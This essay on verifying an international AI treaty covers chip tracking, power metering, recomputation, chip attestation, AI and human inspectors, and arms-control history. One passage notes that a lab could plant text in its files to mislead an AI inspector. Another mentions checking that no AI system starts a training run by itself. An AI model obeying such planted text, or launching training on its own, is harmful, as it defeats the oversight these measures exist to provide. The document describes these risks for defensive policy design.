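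Inspectors wouldn't need to count every chip. In the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, an interview from 2026, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress estimates that about 10,000 inspections a year would give 90 percent confidence that the world's chips were where they should be. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 a year. Whether 10,000 would be enough depends on how many missing chips a treaty can tolerate. If each inspection checked one chip picked at random, 10,000 inspections would have a 90 percent chance of detecting that chips were missing only if at least 4,600 of the 20 million were gone, which is more than enough for a violation.

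Inspectors could do some of the checking remotely, by timing how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so a reply after four milliseconds means the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. NVIDIA already has a version of this. However, MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it to fake the location, so inspectors would still have to check in person.

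Governments would look for undeclared sites with their own remote monitoring, such as satellites and intercepted communications, which arms controllers call national technical means. Satellites find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

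Electricity records have the same weakness. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, a manageable number, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these sites.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think other states could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one near the upper end would be hard to hide. Their estimate relies on open sources, and intelligence agencies may well do better, especially if someone who works at the site talks. But critics are right that small data centres could be hidden, and they may be right about some fairly big ones.

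Companies can rent chips in other countries, so knowing where a chip is doesn't show who is using it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, cites a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on NVIDIA chips rented in Thailand. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore need the cooperation of every country where large numbers of chips are for rent.

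### How long does a violation take?

Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic speed for an H100 training a model in the common 16-bit format. (The earlier figure of 10¹⁵ assumed a chip working closer to its peak and using 8-bit arithmetic, which can at most double the speed.) A thousand chips would then reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 29 days. Sixteen chips, the most the draft lets anyone keep undeclared, would need about five years.

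These times determine how often inspectors have to visit. If inspectors arrive at random, on average T days apart, and always recognise a forbidden training run when they see one, the chance that they catch a run lasting L days is 1 − e^(−L/T).

| Chips at the site | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of catching it with yearly visits | Monthly visits | Weekly visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | under 1% | 9% | 34% |
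| 1,000 | 29 days | 8% | 62% | 98% |
| 100 | 289 days | 55% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 16 | 5 years | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

If the gain from cheating is ten times the penalty, the chance of timely detection has to exceed 0.91 to deter it. To reach that level at a 1,000-chip site, inspectors would have to visit about every twelve days. At a 10,000-chip site, even inspectors who visited weekly would miss two out of three runs, so the site needs permanent instruments or resident inspectors.

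Inspectors don't visit a hidden site, so intelligence agencies have to find it before the training run ends. 29 days is a short time to find one building among many that use a megawatt. A higher ceiling on training compute would make hidden sites much easier to find. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. A secret site with 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach that ceiling. One with 100,000 chips would need about 290 days, during which its owner would have to conceal a power supply large enough for a small city. But a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would also permit models trained with a thousand times as much compute as MIRI would allow.

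### Metering power

Once inspectors have found the chips, measuring their power use is probably the least intrusive way to learn how the owner uses them. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to share their results, and start again, about once a second. Their power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Inference doesn't produce this steady rhythm because requests arrive irregularly. An inspector could clamp a sensor around a supply cable, record the current, and use software to detect the rhythm, without seeing any code or data.

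Identifying a workload from power draw and similar readings works well on a single chip when nobody is trying to disguise it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current drawn by one H200, a newer NVIDIA chip, and told training apart from inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that chips already report, such as power and memory use. They tested 152 workloads, including 59 training runs disguised as something else. Overall accuracy was about 98 percent, but detection fell to 43 percent against the hardest disguise.

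Both pairs of researchers trained their software on examples of forbidden work, so it could miss a new disguise. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded what the declared work looked like and flagged anything that differed from it. His recordings cover 23.4 hours on one H200, hosted by the engineering firm Amodo and running a very small model. On the test day he hid 188 bursts of training inside declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

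The method depends on a recording that contains only declared work. When Kimpson included some training in it, the monitor could miss hidden training and give no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would need close control over the hardware while they made the recording. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but at that rate 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Since a big training run uses many chips at once, inspectors could look for alarms on many chips at the same time, but a test on one chip can't show how well that would work.

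Putting one power meter on the whole building would be simpler. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. They also tested eight ways of hiding the training. The most successful concealed it in up to 73 percent of the five-minute observations, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87 percent of such runs.

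In small-scale training, the successful disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more compute for the same result. If that held at scale, the 29-day run on 1,000 chips would take between 56 and 106 days, giving others more time to notice it. However, the power data all came from a model of a data centre, and other machinery with a regular cycle could cause false alarms.

A meter is much worse at showing how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, took measurements on A100s, an older NVIDIA chip, and found that power alone puts only a loose limit on hidden work, because the same energy can support very different amounts of arithmetic. The limit became far tighter when inspectors could also re-run the declared work and measure how much power it needed. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*,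 is exploring whether inspectors could also give a chip predetermined tasks and time its responses, since a chip that is secretly busy responds differently.

Metering could support a claim such as "this data centre only runs finished models". It can't identify the model or show what the model is used for. The evidence so far comes from single chips and simulations.

### Re-running a sample of the work

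Inspectors could check which model a data centre ran by repeating part of the computation, a method called recomputation. A device on the network cables, called a tap, computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of the data passing through. The inspectors receive only the fingerprints, while the operator stores the data. Later, the inspectors pick some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data. This data goes to a sealed cluster of computers that both sides have examined, which repeats the computation and reports whether the results agree. The operator can't secretly change the stored data because it would no longer match the fingerprints.

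IFP compares random checks of records to a tax audit, which deters people without checking every receipt. If a fraction q of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. About 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator who had falsified one record in a thousand, however much data the site handled. If one record in twenty were false, 60 checks would give about the same chance.

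*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for such a tap on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The United States and China would have trouble agreeing on a chip that neither suspects of containing a back door, so the design does not require one. Optical splitters send each side a copy of what the other side's equipment transmits, to check independently. The device also rewrites the parts of network messages where an operator could hide information.

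The design aims to stop the results of secret computing from leaving the building through the tapped cables. It doesn't stop the computing itself, and guards and cameras would have to deal with hidden transmitters and anyone carrying out a disk. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Inspectors also may not be able to reproduce a model's results exactly. AI chips do many calculations in parallel and round the results, so the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question. Inspectors have to tolerate some mismatch, which a cheat can exploit. Repeating an entire training run would also take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would repeat short stretches between saved versions of the model.

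Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes two pilots now under way. Amodo is building a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of H200s. The system uses DiFR, a technique for checking a model's output despite small differences between runs. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed where people try to defeat verification equipment attached to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded red team (specialists who play the attacker) decides what to test and publishes both failures and successes. The paper gives no results from either pilot. Lucid's results should be more informative than Amodo's, because the equipment's designers don't choose the attacks.

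Recomputation can give strong evidence that an operator described its declared work accurately, but no evidence about work the operator left out of the records. Researchers therefore want to combine it with power meters. If the declared work accounts for only 70 percent of a site's power use, inspectors have a reason to ask about the rest.

### Having the chips report on themselves

A chip could also produce the evidence itself. It would start up only with approved basic software, which would take a fingerprint of each model and program the chip ran. The chip would sign a record of these fingerprints with a secret key stored inside it, and inspectors would check the signature on this record, which is called an attestation.

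Chips from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA already have some of the necessary features. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security says in the Center for Humane Technology interview that operators can often already prove what a chip did, such as which program it ran. The UK's AI Security Institute has used these features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But those parties wanted the tests to succeed. A treaty would also need proof that a chip did nothing forbidden, so the chip would have to produce a signed record of everything it did, and the operator would have to be unable to suppress any of it.

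Today's chips aren't secure enough to justify that much confidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024 alone. A government that has the chips in its own buildings can attack them with far better equipment. Designers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, so a serious one might mean replacing millions of chips.

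By Fist's estimate, new chips would take at least two years to make up most of the world's compute, even if somebody had a finished design today. That allows a year between the final design and the start of production, and another year or more for the chips to spread. Experts disagree about whether it can be done at all, and the estimates in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) range from two years to never.

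### AI inspectors and human inspectors

Some treaty rules concern the purpose of the work, which none of these instruments can measure. IFP suggests using an AI system as the inspector. Both governments would agree on which system to use and what to ask it, such as whether a laboratory had broken a particular rule. The system would read the laboratory's code, logs and messages on secure hardware, report little more than "the agreement was not breached", and then erase its memory.

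The laboratory being inspected could plant text in its files to mislead the AI inspector, and IFP expects a constant contest between such tricks and the defences against them. Both governments would also have to trust the model and the hardware it ran on, which brings back the problem of secure chips. A one-line verdict would be awkward to act on, because a president who wanted to impose sanctions couldn't show anybody the evidence, and the accused government would certainly say the machine was wrong. IFP considers AI inspectors, metering, attestation and recomputation all immature, and counts barely 50 people in the world working on the technical side of AI verification.

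In August 2026, AI Frontiers published a cruder proposal, whole-lab inspection, which needs no new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading laboratories. They could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and read (but not change) messages, work logs, code and records of computing jobs. Most laboratories already collect this material, often including employees' screen contents and keystrokes, so the inspectors would mostly need permission to see it. The inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and have AI agents search the rest for anything suspicious.

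Inspectors with this much access could check compliance with rules that no meter could monitor. To restrain automated research, they could limit how long AI agents work without supervision, track how much compute the laboratory uses for its own inference, and make sure that no AI system starts a training run by itself. They could also police post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a useful one, by comparing the model's abilities before and after and checking which skills the training material was meant to improve. For example, a treaty might permit training for medical diagnosis but forbid training that made the model much better at everything.

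Whole-lab inspection would be very good at catching a laboratory that broke the rules in its normal offices with its normal staff. It would work less well against a government that was helping the laboratory cheat, because the inspectors would depend on logs produced by their hosts, and the government could move the forbidden work to a site they had never heard of. To find such sites, the proposal relies on counting chips and watching for large data centres, with the limits already described. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that methods based on people depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. As AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so fewer could reveal it. The proposal would also expose many commercial secrets, though its supporters think China and the United States could steal these anyway.

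### Scattered training and outdated limits

Critics also say that cheats could avoid large data centres by spreading a training run over many small ones. MIRI accepts that monitoring only the large ones would encourage this. Under MIRI's draft, a cluster of 16 chips would not have to be declared, and 63 such clusters would contain 1,008 chips. If they worked together as efficiently as a single cluster, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. At half that efficiency, they would need about two months.

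Supply-chain accounting, however, would still show that a thousand chips were missing, even if they were spread across many sites. The sites would also have to exchange large amounts of data, and a treaty could limit the speed of their connections. These measures would work fairly well for chips sold after tracking begins, but poorly for the million or so that nobody can account for now.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem because they help cheats even if every chip is accounted for. IFP thinks the compute needed for a given capability may now be falling by a factor of ten or more each year, rather than three. With today's algorithms, sixteen chips would need five years to match what 10²⁴ FLOP can achieve. After two years of improvement, they could do it in about 200 days at the threefold rate, or 18 days at the tenfold rate.

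Governments could keep lowering the ceiling, but then they would have to find and inspect ever smaller sites. Covering sites with 100 chips instead of 10,000 would raise the number of data centres from around a thousand to tens of thousands. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail before the other parts of a treaty do, because inspectors can still monitor the chips they know about after the ceiling falls.

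*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats verification as a way to control the most advanced models for long enough to understand them and prepare defences before others catch up, rather than as a way to hold back a fixed capability forever. This seems right, and it means that a treaty's value depends on how governments use that time. Restrictions on chip production and on research into more efficient training could give them more time, but would be more burdensome.

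A ceiling on training also doesn't cover research done by finished models, which looks like permitted inference on a power meter. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference, because the model learns from the results of attempting tasks, and those attempts are themselves inference. Kimpson's tests didn't include this kind of training.

Recomputation could show which model the laboratory ran and what it asked the model to do, so inspectors could at least discover that a large share of its compute was going into AI research. Whole-lab inspectors could see this from job records. Either method could support a simple rule, such as a cap on the compute a laboratory uses for its own research. IFP gives the example of a rule allowing reinforcement learning only to make models safer, which may be impossible to verify even in principle. A treaty that covers automated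 research will probably need crude limits on quantities that inspectors can measure.

### Are the methods ready now?

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They judge that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. States would have to install special monitoring hardware in data centres and build at least one data centre that both sides had verified, where they could run confidential checks. Harack and colleagues expect verification of detailed rules about AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years.

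Harack and colleagues reach these conclusions on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that scattered training works almost as well as training in one place, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty has to cover secret military and intelligence work without exposing it. A plan that works under these assumptions should also work under easier conditions. But the five years start only when a serious effort begins. Seventeen months after the report appeared, the field has some promising tests on single chips and a few pilots.

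*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published the same month, offers a similarly hopeful view of the long run. It proposes six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should provide evidence of compliance largely by itself, so a violator would have to evade all six. If four independent layers each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it about 94 percent of the time. Real layers wouldn't be fully independent, since a government that organised a cover-up would prepare for all six. The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. According to the paper, it will probably remain possible to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

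AI Frontiers, by contrast, maintains that human inspectors would be enough today. This contradicts the Oxford report less than it seems to, because the Oxford report requires a method that protects secrets, and whole-lab inspection does not try to protect them. The Oxford report also covers military and intelligence agencies, while whole-lab inspection covers companies. Anthropic seems unlikely to admit a Chinese inspector, and the National Security Agency much less likely.

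Fist takes a middle position. He thinks existing chip features, combined with human inspections, could support a basic system within a year, but that a determined government could easily break the chip features. He also reports that many people at the leading laboratories expect AI systems to be able to build their own successors within 18 months, which is less time than it takes to bring out a new chip. If they are right, the first AI treaty would have to rely on inspectors, meters, intelligence agencies and perhaps early network taps.

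Such a treaty would also have to use blunt rules. Koopmanschap and Barten note that when inspectors can't tell what a data centre is doing, they can still cut its power and check that it stays off. IFP worries that without better tools, an agreement to pace AI development could turn into an agreement to pause it. A government could verify today that a large, known data centre was switched off, but it would have much more trouble verifying that a running one was being used to improve models only at the agreed speed.

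## Do inspections give away too many secrets?

Closer inspection would let an AI treaty set more detailed rules. But even a state that intends to comply may refuse closer inspection, because inspectors could learn how to attack its data centres or copy its models. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

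Inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this problem explains why arms control is rare better than the more common explanation, fear of secret cheating. They say a state can always prove it isn't arming by opening its territory, and that inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race.

### How much access is enough, and how much is too much?

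In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly arm while another watches it. The watching state can make a deal or take action such as going to war or building up its own arms. A deal spares both states the damage and expense of such action, and the watching state can use some of what it saves to reward the other for complying. The watching state needs enough access to catch cheating, but access also improves its chances in a war, and with too much it would do better to attack than to keep the deal. A deal is therefore possible only if the access needed to catch cheating is less than the amount that would make attacking the better choice.

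If we ignore the discount on future gains, the minimum comes from the condition

(a + d × (1 − a)) × R ≥ a × G − k

Here a is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance of detecting one that hasn't succeeded yet. R is the largest reward available for complying, G is how much better off a successful cheat is than one that gets caught, and k is the cost of trying. The cheat loses the reward whether it gets caught or succeeds, because success makes its new weapons known.

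Suppose R is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the watching state needs a detection rate of about 33 percent. If the chance is 20 percent, it needs about 88 percent. If any access that gave a detection rate above 50 percent would also reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile, a deal would be possible when the chance of success is 10 percent but not when it is 20 percent. Faster AI research would therefore make a treaty harder to reach even if inspections revealed no more than before.

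The model also implies, surprisingly, that if access carried no danger, some level of it would support a deal however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect detection, the watching state would learn of a violation immediately and could respond as well as it could have without a treaty, so signing would leave it no worse off. This assumes that each period is short, so that cheating achieves little before the other side reacts.

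### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to get Saddam Hussein overthrown at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to enter palaces where Saddam lived and to question the office that had hidden the weapons programmes and also ran his personal security. On captured tapes, he and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

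The same mistake could happen with AI. If a laboratory shut foreign inspectors out of one research group, the inspectors' government couldn't tell whether the laboratory was hiding a forbidden training run or a valuable algorithm.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily follow the work. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, and the powers never agreed on any. The British navy feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen. France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

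A 1964 proposal to freeze missile numbers failed partly over inspections, but a similar deal succeeded in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit the later success to spy satellites, which could count missile launchers.

They calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the cases important, but we can't tell from the figure how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented. For example, Germany and Japan later abandoned the naval treaties for political reasons. The records of officials worrying about what inspectors would see are better evidence for the theory.

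### Telling forbidden uses from permitted ones

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study 24 weapons technologies that also have civilian uses to explain why this problem is worse for some than for others. The severity depends on how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, because that determines how closely inspectors have to look. It also depends on how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, because inspectors of a widespread technology will see more that has nothing to do with the treaty.

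| Military and civilian uses | How widespread | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy to tell apart | narrow | long-range missiles since 1970 | limits, with several ways to check them |
| hard to tell apart | narrow | production of nuclear fuel | limits with intrusive inspections |
| easy to tell apart | widespread | warships | limits with remote monitoring or restricted inspections |
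| hard to tell apart | widespread | cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 | almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom row a "dead zone". The one agreement they find there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

A technology can move between rows. American intelligence could easily tell early Soviet satellites from orbiting weapons, but by the late 1970s a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States refused. The Reagan administration said inspections might reveal too much about its other space systems. Three rounds of talks failed. Missiles moved the other way once the superpowers put them in underground silos, which looked nothing like civilian launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe think this change helped the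 missile deal of the 1970s, apart from any improvement in satellites.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Inspectors would need to see the code to tell whether a system was military, and governments would not want to reveal it because so many of their other systems will contain AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, also says that arms control was never built for a general-purpose capability like AI. Vaynman and Volpe suggest making rules about how states use such technologies instead of what they possess, but other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

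But the forecast may not apply to limits on training. The 24 technologies are complete weapons or the vehicles that carry them, and the study deliberately leaves out components such as microprocessors. A ceiling on training compute would also cover both military and civilian models, so inspectors would only have to tell a large training run from other computing. That would make large training runs more like warships, which are easy to recognise but hard to inspect without revealing other secrets. A treaty that also limited AI research done by finished models would probably be back in the dead zone, because this research looks much like ordinary inference.

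### Daley's three warnings

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) tests these ideas on an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of compute. Laboratories and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run secretariat would compare reports of chip use with lists of chips. If the secretariat found a discrepancy, it could ask for access. Nobody would have to stop training. The two governments would want this agreement only if they valued early warning, and one that expected a small lead to become permanent would have no reason to join.

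Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, warns that evidence of compliance also reveals secrets. To confirm the size of a training run, the secretariat might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. It would also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work.

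He also warns that better analysis makes the same data more useful to both inspectors and spies. A series of signed reports from chips could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. An analyst who combined the reports with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and published research might work out when the next model was due. A rival could also store the data and analyse it again years later with better AI.

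The third warning is that politicians decide how much doubt is acceptable. Daley takes this from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes a dispute about muffling a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents of a test ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of getting caught. Daley expects similar disputes about how small an undeclared training run a treaty must be able to detect, and how soon.

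He thinks the three problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying shares less data, so its rival is less sure that the state is complying. The rival's politicians use this doubt to demand more access, which increases the first state's fear of spying.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, political pressure raises the minimum access, while better analysis lowers both the minimum and the maximum. Suppose inspectors need ten kinds of record today. If better software made each record twice as useful for both detection and spying, they would need only five, which would reveal about as much as the ten do now. Better analysis shrinks the room for a deal only if it helps spies more than it helps inspectors.

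Inspections may well give away too many secrets over time, because a record that comes too late to help inspectors stop a training run can still show spies how the laboratory works. However, many AI secrets go out of date within a couple of years. Requiring inspectors to delete records soon after checking them would reduce the danger, if the inspected state could confirm the deletion.

The political pressure can also ease. In negotiations for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". It dropped this demand partly because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right to enter American plants. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals objected to inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Each side had a reason to moderate its demands, so the spiral Daley describes is a real risk but not inevitable.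 He supports each warning with history or argument, but gives no example of all three dangers escalating together.

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. The inspected state should be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, and experts should test how much information leaks when inspectors ask repeated questions or combine the answers with other data. He also wants both sides to agree beforehand which ways of cheating to test, so that opponents can't keep inventing new ones. He accepts that some information will leak anyway, and says nobody knows whether filtering would work against a determined state.

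### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

Inspectors have solved a problem like this before. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which a factory in Votkinsk was still assembling. The two missiles had the same first stage but second stages of different sizes. Opening every canister that left the factory would have shown the Americans which missile was inside, but it would also have exposed a weapon the Soviet Union was allowed to keep.

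Instead, about 30 Americans lived beside the factory and watched the gate. They could pass any railcar carrying a missile through CargoScan, a large X-ray machine. A rocket motor absorbs much more radiation than the air around it, so the scan showed the edges of the second stage, and the inspectors could work out its dimensions without opening the canister. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, Fist says the designers chose X-rays because they could measure the missile's diameter without revealing other parts of its design.

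The Soviet side still had to trust that the machine, which American engineers had developed, would record only what the two governments had agreed. In early 1990 Soviet officials objected to the operating procedures and to how the Americans stored the images. Lifflander (2015) traces the resulting "Votkinsk missile crisis" to a disagreement over whether CargoScan was ready for use. In March the factory shipped three missiles without a scan. The inspectors had one canister opened and looked inside, which was more intrusive than the X-ray would have been.

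The American secretary of state protested, and experts from both countries spent five days at the site agreeing on new procedures. CargoScan was working by the end of the month, about 20 months after the first inspectors arrived. Soviet officials later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

CargoScan worked because the size of one part was enough to identify a banned missile. The closest equivalent for AI would be the total FLOP used in a training run, which could show whether the run was over a limit without revealing how the model works. Inspectors would need to look much more closely to check compliance with a rule about which training methods a laboratory may use.

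### Checking a computation without reading it

Cryptography might allow that closer look without exposing the data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a scheme in which the laboratory's hardware produces a cryptographic commitment, a fingerprint like those used in recomputation, for each piece of work. The laboratory later brings the real data to a neutral data centre that both governments oversee. Computers there compare the data with the commitments, run the agreed checks and release only the results.

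A fingerprint alone doesn't hide data that a rival can guess. If a record contained only the number of chips used in a training run, and that number was between 1 and 100,000, a rival could fingerprint every possible number in under a second and see which one matched. Cryptographers prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to each record before fingerprinting it.

Human inspectors remember what they see, but programmers can write inspection code that keeps none of the data it reads, and both governments can examine that code before it runs. The inspecting government may also have secrets to protect. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons contains some of that knowledge, and a laboratory that saw the questions in advance could train its model to pass. The neutral data centre would therefore hide the test from the laboratory and the laboratory's data from the inspectors.

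Harack thinks today's secure chips are probably good enough for checks on commercial models, such as the UK pilot with Anthropic. He wouldn't trust them to keep state secrets from the United States or China.

### What would remain exposed

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information. Weekly verdicts from 1,000 data centres would add up to 52,000 bits a year, or 6.5 kilobytes. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can fill a terabyte, about 150 million times as much. Nobody could steal a model through these verdicts, although their timing might reveal something about a laboratory's schedule.

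The weights would be at greater risk inside the system that produces the verdicts, because recomputation requires a copy of the model. A neutral data centre holding models from several laboratories would be a very attractive target for spies. Copying the weights would give a spy more than photographing a missile does, because the spy would have a working model and would not need to build one.

Algorithms are harder to protect from human inspectors, because a valuable idea may be short enough to memorise. Inspections would make these ideas much easier to steal, even if supporters of whole-lab inspection are right that rivals could steal some of them anyway.

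Customers would lose some privacy too. A random sample of a chatbot's work would include private conversations and company documents. The sealed computers might never show these to a person, but customers would have to trust an arrangement they hadn't negotiated.

New monitoring equipment could also help hackers. A sensor clamped around a power cable is fairly safe because it isn't connected to the servers, though its readings could still reveal when training happens. Network taps and software inside chips handle the data itself, or fingerprints of it, so a hidden flaw could give an attacker a way in. Each government would have to examine the other's equipment and every later update.

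Finally, a treaty would reveal where the chips are. Satellites can already find the largest data centres, but a full register would add the smaller ones and show how much computing each could do. If governments threaten to enforce the treaty through sabotage, the register could serve as a list of targets. Governments could exclude military sites, as the nuclear deal with Iran excluded bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend that exclusion because inspecting the bases could have helped the United States choose targets, and Iran might never have accepted such inspections. But excluding military sites from an AI treaty would give a government an obvious place to continue forbidden training.

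## What does the record of arms control show about cheating?

States have broken arms control treaties that had no inspectors and treaties that allowed hundreds of inspections. The table compares six well-known cases. It can only include violations that somebody noticed, so it probably makes detection look more reliable than it is.

| Case | What the treaty banned | Checks | Violation | What followed |
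|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet Union | all biological weapons | none | huge secret programme, exposed by a defector in 1989 | private pressure, later Western aid |
| Non-proliferation treaty, Iraq | making nuclear weapons | visits to declared sites | secret enrichment, found in 1991 after a war | inspectors dismantled the programme |
| Non-proliferation treaty, North Korea | making nuclear weapons | visits and laboratory samples | undeclared plutonium, found in 1992 | an eight-year freeze, then withdrawal and a bomb |
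| INF Treaty, Russia | ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | visits and resident inspectors until 2001 | a forbidden cruise missile, announced in 2014 | the United States left in 2019 |
| New START, Russia | more than 1,550 deployed strategic warheads | up to 18 visits a year by each side | open refusal of inspections from 2022 | the United States withheld its own data; expiry in 2026 |
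| Chemical Weapons Convention, Syria | all chemical weapons | visits to declared sites | incomplete declaration, further attacks | air strikes, loss of voting rights |

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. President Nixon signed it in April 1972 and it took effect in March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. It has no inspectors, and later negotiations to add them failed. A government that suspects another of violating the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

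The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and signed it at once. According to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), Soviet leaders considered it a worthless piece of paper because they didn't believe the United States would be foolish enough to give up its own weapons. In 1973 and 1974 the Politburo created an organisation now known as Biopreparat, which hid weapons work behind civilian biotechnology. At its height it had 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees, and genuine civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site. The defence ministry's own laboratories probably employed another 15,000 people. At least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of agent, and missiles with plague warheads were available before 1985.

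In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. Davis recalls that a senior British official still called the biological threat "nebulous" that year. Western governments took the threat seriously only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Soviet weapons program's institutes, defected in 1989. A British and American team visited Biopreparat in January 1991, and a second senior defector arrived in 1992.

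This is a problem for proposals that rely on insiders to reveal secret AI projects. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies. The Soviet programme employed more than ten times as many people and still stayed mostly hidden for about fifteen years. Soviet scientists couldn't easily travel or talk to journalists, and many probably knew only their own part of the work. An American laboratory would surely leak sooner, but a secret project run by the Chinese state might not.

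The Soviet Union also faced very few consequences for cheating. Western leaders raised the matter privately because they wanted Soviet cooperation on other things, which is roughly what Iklé had predicted. They later helped Russia convert the institutes to civilian work. Western experts never got into some of the defence ministry's laboratories, and the US State Department still accuses Russia of having a biological weapons programme.

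### How much can go missing?

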